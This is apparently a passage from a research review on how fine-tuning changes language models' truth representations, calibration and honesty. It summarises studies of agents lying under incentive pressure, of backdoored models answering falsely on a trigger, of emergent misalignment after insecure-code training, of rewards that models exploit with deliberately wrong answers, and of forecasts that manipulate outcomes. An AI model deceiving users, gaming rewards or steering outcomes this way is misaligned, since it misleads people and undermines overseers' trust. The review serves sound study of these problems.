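Ying and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that fine-tuning changes truth features themselves. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis proposes that a model has some directions that track truth in almost every domain, some that work in several domains, and some that work in only one. To test it, they repeatedly trained a probe on all domains together and removed its direction from the activations. The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate in every domain. After removing several general directions and others shared by some domains, they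 could still train accurate probes for a single domain, but these probes did little better than chance in other domains.

They then asked what determines whether a probe for one kind of falsehood works on another. The ordinary angle between two probes predicted transfer only moderately well (R² of 0.56). A measure that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot predicted it almost perfectly (R² of 0.98). This fits Tsatsos's result that large rotations did little harm.

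Ying and colleagues studied what fine-tuning had changed by training probes on definitions, facts, logic and fiction, and testing them on sycophantic lies. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the fine-tuned versions. The change was similar in the Qwen models.

The researchers trained new probes within each model, so they did not test whether a probe trained before fine-tuning stops working afterward. They found that fine-tuning changed how two kinds of falsehood relate to each other, making them more separate. This could help explain why fine-tuned models are more sycophantic, but the comparison doesn't show whether the separation causes sycophancy or results from it. Either way, a lie detector trained on simple false statements is less likely to catch flattery after fine-tuning, even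 if it still works perfectly on those statements.

### When a probe detects the training itself

Probes can also suggest a change in truth features that isn't there. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Before training, the best probes separated "honest" from "dishonest" activations with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. Afterward, probes separated the two copies almost perfectly, and in four of the five models they did so within the first three layers.

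Probes' ability to identify a model trained on wrong answers does not show that the training created a strong representation of dishonesty. Zolfaghari also trained pairs of copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes could distinguish those too, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Almost any difference in training may be detectable this way.

The fingerprint and the supposed honesty direction were nearly perpendicular, so the probe may have found something more than the fingerprint. But the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions, which is hard to reconcile with its score of at least 0.91 on a separate set of exam questions. Attempts to steer the models along the direction often produced repetitive nonsense. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about truth features, but it shows that researchers comparing differently trained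 models need a control trained on unrelated data.

### Lying about something the model can state correctly

A model's honesty can change while its knowledge stays the same. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model first answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund on their card. If it answers correctly, it plays a customer-service agent under pressure to save the company money. In this role, Llama-3.1-8B made false claims in 51% of the dialogues.

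The researchers sampled many dialogues and ran supervised fine-tuning on those in which the customer received what they were owed. The share of dialogues with lies fell to 40%. DPO and 50 steps of reinforcement learning toward the same outcome had no clear effect, and rewarding the company's preferred outcome did not clearly increase lying. The trained versions of the model all answered 67% to 73% of the neutral questions correctly.

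This is only modest evidence that training can change honesty separately from knowledge. One of the ten trained versions showed a clear change in how often it lied. If training had no effect and the ten tests were independent, at least one would still appear to show a change about 40% of the time. The training runs were also small, so the null results don't show that stronger rewards would be harmless.

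In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate separately how likely their answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it, which a single confidence rating combines. After fine-tuning on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, a Qwen model reported that it could defend its deceptive answers more firmly, but its ratings of how likely those answers were to be true did not rise to match.

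Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be true. But these ratings are also outputs, so we can't tell from them whether the training changed the models' internal truth features or only taught the models to defend their answers consistently.

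### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behavior from a narrow fine-tuning task to unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident and reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example by calling for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

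Whether fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model behave badly elsewhere depends on the intention that the examples imply. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writers, so it can fit the insecure code by adopting the persona of a malicious writer, which also behaves badly in other contexts.

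*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this explanation with interventions. In a model that had not yet undergone any harmful fine-tuning, the researchers found a small set of activation directions shared across four unrelated domains. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing them only from the parameter updates barely reduced it, to 26.6%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. Fine-tuning apparently only needs to activate a bad persona that already exists in the model.

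Two other studies also point to structure that existed before fine-tuning or recurs across fine-tuned models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on those questions afterward. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, by their connection to misalignment. Three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tuned model.

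The explanation is still disputed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that existing accounts depend on subjectively defined manipulations of internal representations, and asks whether the spread would look surprising from the base model's perspective. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) considers the cause an open question and doubts the usual measurements. It cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially changes the measured rate for the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark compares each harmful fine-tuned model with a harmless control across eight kinds of behavior.

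If the persona explanation is right, emergent misalignment shows that keeping what a model learned in pretraining can be harmful. Features that help the model predict villains remain available after fine-tuning, as the truth direction does, and a narrow set of examples can activate them.

### How much different kinds of training make a model forget

Some fine-tuning reduces a model's general abilities, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5%, but made it worse at other tasks.

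| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | −19.6 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | −13.9 |
| Recognizing invented answers (HaluEval) | −9.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −9.4 |

The squared loss of the model's stated confidence also rose by 14.7 points on a 100-point scale. Without probes, we can't tell from these scores whether the model lost knowledge or, like Llama in Shi and colleagues' experiment, just stopped using it well.

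Learning the new facts did not require this much forgetting. Prashant and colleagues proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, one training step can raise the loss on old tasks by at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L,

where L is the loss on the current examples, η is the learning rate (the size of the step), and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Examples that the model predicts badly permit the most damage. Making η proportional to 1/√L keeps this limit steady, since the model then takes smaller steps on difficult examples. With this change alone, the model reached 83.3% on the new facts and lost only 2.6 points on TruthfulQA and 0.8 on MMLU.

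Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025) links forgetting to how far fine-tuning shifts the model's answers on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, while supervised examples may be unlike anything it would write.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts. If training removes the wrong solutions and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones, the divergence KL(new‖old) is log 4, or 1.4 nats. If training makes the model always write a single correct solution that it used to write once in a million attempts, the divergence is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Both trained models solve the problem every time, but the second divergence is about ten times as large.

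*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence accounts for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. In Tsatsos's preliminary tests, the available reinforcement-learning versions of the models had barely changed internally. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the versions trained on DeepSeek's examples.

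Such small changes can still ruin calibration. In the earlier example of reward training, raising an answer's probability from 60% to 92% requires a divergence of only 0.26 nats, so a model can retain nearly all its knowledge and still become badly overconfident.

### From sturdy to fragile

The table orders the properties by how well they seem to survive ordinary fine-tuning.

| Property | Typical effect of fine-tuning | Confidence in its place |
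|---|---|---|
| Storage of simple facts, and the direction that separates true statements from false ones | Little change | High for models with about 8 billion parameters |
| Signals that a request is harmful or a question unanswerable | The direction may rotate, but old probes still work | Moderate |
| Relations between different kinds of falsehood | Sycophantic lies become more distinct | Moderate |
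| Scores on tests of knowledge and truthfulness | Anything from almost no loss to about 20 points | Low, because it depends on the training method |
| Calibrated token probabilities | Often much worse, especially after preference training | Moderate |
| Admitting ignorance, refusing harmful requests and staying honest under pressure | Can change quickly in either direction | High |

The contrast between the top and bottom of this ordering is well supported. Probes for simple truths transferred with almost no drop in performance, while Baines and colleagues made a model largely stop following its charter by changing 2% of its fine-tuning examples. The order in the middle is much less certain, because no single experiment measured all these properties in the same models.

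Probing is also a less demanding test than observing behavior. A probe succeeds if the information is present anywhere in a layer, but good conduct requires the model to find the information, use it and state it honestly. Internal features would therefore look more robust than behavior even if fine-tuning damaged every step equally.

World models are missing from the table because none of these experiments measured one before and after fine-tuning. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and fairly light training. Long reinforcement learning could change internal features far more than the short runs described here. Repeating the probe test at several points during a long run would show whether it does.

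## Training objectives that keep or restore these properties

Fine-tuning harms a model's calibration and its tendency to answer "I don't know" more than it harms stored knowledge, so developers may be able to recover much of what is lost. Xiao and colleagues and Leng and colleagues corrected particular kinds of overconfidence. Explicit multicalibration can correct errors within groups, and careful selection of pretraining data can improve a model's behavior. Developers can also change what fine-tuning rewards, change how benchmarks grade answers, keep consulting the base model, or train the system only to predict and not to act.

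### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q after each answer and subtracted the squared loss of that number, also called a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

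where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if the stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.20 if it is 100%.

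Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed at least one of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table shows the calibration error of the model's stated confidence on such questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
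|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's large error is consistent with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured from repeated samples, because here the model had to write its confidence as a number. Few texts follow an answer with an accurate estimate of the writer's chance of being right.

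The prompt also asked the model to reason about its uncertainty, but the reward accounted for most of the improvement. Giving the same prompt to the model trained only on correctness lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without that reasoning.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. When sampled answers to one question contradicted each other, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. A proper loss in fine-tuning, like one in pretraining, constrains the model mainly on the kind of questions it trains on.

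### Rewards that pay for deliberate mistakes

A proper loss rewards accurate confidence in any answer, including a bad one. If training used the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would lose 0.24 on average, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence would lose nothing. Adding a point for correct answers removes the incentive to give bad ones if the point is large enough relative to the penalty.

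Tan, Lin and colleagues worked out how large the reward for correctness has to be relative to the calibration penalty in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). If the Brier penalty counts double, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On such questions the model gets more reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. With a cross-entropy penalty that counts once, this happens below about 65%. Damani and colleagues had already proved that their own weighting avoids this problem and that cross-entropy does not.

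To see whether models exploit such rewards, Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs. The table shows its accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
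| Correctness − cross-entropy | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula suggests. With the same reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of difficult math problems, even on the easier ones, but barely fell on another math dataset. The formula can therefore be used to identify which rewards a model could exploit, but not to predict whether the model will learn to do so in a given training run. Some of the failed responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might prefer that to a poor guess, but not when the model could have found the right answer.

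A safe reward may still be hard to train on. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that learning to reason becomes brittle when a model must also learn to match its confidence to correctness. It proposes the weaker target of giving more confidence to partial solutions that are more likely to succeed. This teaches a model to rank its attempts but not to state correct probabilities.

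### Calibrating the answer token

Developers may prefer to read confidence from the probability of the token that gives the answer, since this requires no extra text. After reinforcement learning, that probability is usually close to 100%. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen3 models that reason before they choose an option. They sampled 64 responses per question from the models before any further training. In at least 94% of the responses, the answer token already had a probability above 99%, so reinforcement learning had almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce.

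They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different option. The model switched to that option in at least 92% of cases, again assigning it a probability close to 100%. The answer token evidently repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability reflects how clear that conclusion is, not how likely it is to be true.

Calibration-aware reinforcement learning trains the answer token separately from the rest of the response, which receives the usual reward. If the answer is right, a cross-entropy loss pushes the token's probability toward 100%. If it is wrong, the loss pushes the probabilities of all the options toward equality. On commonsense questions, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-1.7B from 24.4% to 16.0% without lowering its accuracy of 73.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct options gave a lower ECE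 (7.4%) but also lower accuracy (68.6%). On a second dataset not used in training, the new method gave better calibration than supervised fine-tuning for the two larger models and slightly worse calibration for the smallest.

The remaining overconfidence may arise partly because this loss isn't minimized when the model's probability equals its chance of being right. When an answer is right with probability p and there are K options, the average target for the chosen option is p + (1 − p)/K. With two options, an answer that is right 60% of the time should therefore get a probability of 80%. Training toward the true option would remove this bias, but the answer would then sometimes contradict the reasoning before it, which Yaldiz and colleagues wanted to avoid. They tested only Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

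### Grading that makes guessing costly

Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage developers to build models that guess. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Someone with a probability p of being right can expect to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

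This scheme is closely related to the Brier reward. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and an examiner then draws a random threshold t with density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds are more likely. The answer counts only if c is above t. On average, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², which is the reward Damani and colleagues used. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that every reward that favors both accurate confidence and the best available answer is a weighted mixture of such threshold rewards, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

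Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that graders state the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions. They compared four leading models with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

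| Model | Accuracy, no stated penalty | With safeguard | Score, stated penalty of 1 | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors for every model. A developer would adopt it if they scored models with the stated penalty for errors, but not if they looked only at accuracy. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question stated the penalty, so they would have done better by never answering.

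Most popular benchmarks don't grade this way. Of the ten influential evaluations that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. They mention a recent "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. ConfidenceBench scores stated probabilities with a proper loss, but specialized tests like this have little influence while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

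Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could therefore learn to abstain when a prompt contains scoring rules but still guess when unsure in ordinary conversation. The right threshold also depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people an elevator can carry. Scoring each question with a hidden penalty suited to it would test whether a model can infer the right threshold, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is.

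### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Developers can also use the penalty as a training reward, with a different threshold in each prompt. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model's error rate stayed about the same whatever threshold the prompt stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

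The division can erase the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose half of the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, which the adjustment leaves unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the adjustment also turns them into 1 and −1. The size of the penalty can affect training only if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

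The researchers removed the division, but the penalty then approaches infinity as t approaches 100%, which can make training unstable. They therefore multiplied all rewards for a given threshold by (1 − t)^b and raised b gradually from 0 to 1. This doesn't change which questions are worth answering, but it reduces the influence of high thresholds late in training, after the model has learned to tell thresholds apart.

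With this method, Qwen3-4B abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and on 49% at a threshold of 90%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. When the prompt required it to answer every question, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only for correctness (57.4% versus 58.2%). On competition math, it responded to small changes in the threshold and to thresholds higher than any it had seen in training.

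The average accuracy of 81% is below the requested 90%, and some results were much worse. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, a version with 30 billion parameters missed the requested accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. On grade-school math, it always met the target. The reward can train a model to act on its confidence, but it cannot make that confidence accurate when the model is unaware that it doesn't know a fact.

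### Averaging the base and fine-tuned models

Developers who still have the base model can use it to correct the fine-tuned one. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this by merging the two models' parameters. In the simplest version, each parameter of the merged model is

(1 − λ) × base value + λ × fine-tuned value.

Merging the models requires no training, and a developer can try several values of λ with little compute. Hu and colleagues mostly merged along an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, but other merging methods gave similar results.

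Fine-tuning badly damaged calibration in all seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models in the main comparison. On a test of academic knowledge, Gemma-3-12B's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. Merging the fine-tuned model with its base model recovered much of the calibration, and the merged model was sometimes more accurate than either. On graduate-level science questions, a merged Llama-3.1-8B with λ = 0.7 was right 33.0% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the fine-tuned one. Its ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the fine-tuned model. For the 12B and 27B Gemma models, the best merge was more than 4 percentage points more accurate than the fine-tuned model.

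Merging weakens everything that fine-tuning added, including the behavior developers wanted. As λ fell, the models followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text. No merged model was less safe than its base model, but a base model is a low standard for a public assistant. Hu and colleagues recommend full safety testing of any merged model. They have no formal theory of why a merged model can outperform both of the models it combines, so developers have to find a good λ by experiment.

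### Reading confidence from the base model

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and uses the base model only to score its answers. The confidence in an answer is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens, given the question. Unlike temperature scaling, this method doesn't need questions with known answers.

The table shows the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of open questions and one multiple-choice test (MMLU).

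| Questions | Its own token probabilities | Its stated confidence | Base model's probabilities | Temperature scaling with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.357 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.201 | 0.038 | 0.031 |

Across three model families, BaseCal's average ECE was 0.164. That is 42.9% lower than the 0.287 of stated confidence, which was the best of the general methods that need no known answers. BaseCal's ECE was small on trivia but ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 on SQuAD, which is far too high to trust its confidence scores as they stand.

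Part of the remaining error may come from how BaseCal measures confidence. It averages the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and that average depends on wording as well as truth. Nakkiran and colleagues instead found calibration in the total probability of all answers with the same meaning, which BaseCal doesn't compute.

Running a second model takes a lot of extra compute, so Tan, Yang and colleagues also trained a linear map from the fine-tuned model's final activations to those of the base model. Passing the mapped activations through the base model's output layer gave an average ECE of 0.186, almost as good as running the whole base model. The map worked about equally well on datasets it had not been trained on, whereas temperature scaling did much worse when it was fitted on one dataset and applied to another. This is further evidence that fine-tuning preserves much of the information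 needed for well-calibrated confidence but stops the output from reflecting it.

BaseCal depends on the base model judging answers well, which it may not do where developers most want help. Base models lose their calibration when they reason at length, and Tan, Yang and colleagues did not test reasoning models. A base model also cannot recognize facts learned only in fine-tuning. Outsiders can rarely try the method on commercial systems, because companies seldom release the base models behind them.

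### Keeping the system a predictor

All these methods accept that developers will train the model to pursue rewards, and they try to limit the damage. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories by their probability. If two plausible theories disagreed, the answer would reflect both.

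The system would also treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, and estimate separately whether the sentence is true. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system to help human scientists, and as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an AI agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. They presented it as a research plan, so it has no results to compare with those of the other approaches.

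In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues explored how people might safely use a more ordinary predictor. In their approach, called conditioning predictive models, someone gives the model the opening of a document that would probably continue in a useful way, such as a paper by a careful research group, and the model predicts the rest. Their main worry was that the most likely author of a brilliant future paper might be an AI, possibly a dangerous one. An accurate predictor would then imitate that AI, just as a base model imitates a swindler when continuing the swindler's letter.

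A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to achieve some aim, then carry out that action. The predictor would have acquired no aims from minimizing the loss, but the whole system would pursue whatever aim the program supplied.

### Forecasts that influence what they predict

Proper losses favor true probabilities only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose a widely trusted model's probability that a bank will fail is published. If the published probability is 50%, some customers withdraw their money, and the bank then has a 50% chance of failing. If it is 90%, far more customers withdraw their money, and the chance becomes 90%.

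| Published forecast | Chance of failure afterward | Expected squared loss | Expected cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a lower loss under either function because announcing it makes the outcome more predictable. This is true whatever people want to happen to the bank. If announcing 10% were also self-fulfilling, it would have the same loss as announcing 90%, so minimizing the loss gives no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it.

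When forecasts influence outcomes, the one with the lowest expected loss may not be calibrated. Suppose that forecasting a probability of v for an event makes its actual probability 0.1 + 0.8v. Only a forecast of 50% then matches the resulting probability, and its expected squared loss is 0.25. A forecast of 100% makes the event 90% likely, so its expected loss is only 0.10. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved in 2023 that proper losses generally have this flaw in such settings.

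Whether a model learns to exploit the flaw depends on the training method. In pretraining, predictions can't change the text because it already exists. Even when forecasts did affect the outcomes in the training data, ordinary gradient descent treats each outcome as fixed and moves the forecast toward it. In the last example, a forecast of 100% would lead to an event frequency of 90%, so training would lower the forecast to 90%. The frequency would then be 82%, and repeated training would bring the forecast down to 50%. Reinforcement learning with the same squared loss can instead teach the model to manipulate outcomes. It tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score best, so it would move toward 0% or 100%. Developers who kept whichever version of a model had the best public record would also be selecting for manipulation.

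Pretraining doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may still have to forecast events that depend on how people react to its forecast. If 50% and 90% would each be accurate once announced, the facts alone don't determine which the model should announce, and its training has given it no reason to choose the one that people would prefer.

Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the incentive to manipulate events by hiding some forecasts at random and training the model only on those. A forecast that nobody reads can't influence the event it predicts, so the model gains nothing from manipulation. But the model then learns to estimate, for example, how likely a bank is to fail if nobody sees the forecast, and customers who read the forecast need to know how likely the bank is to fail now that they have read it.
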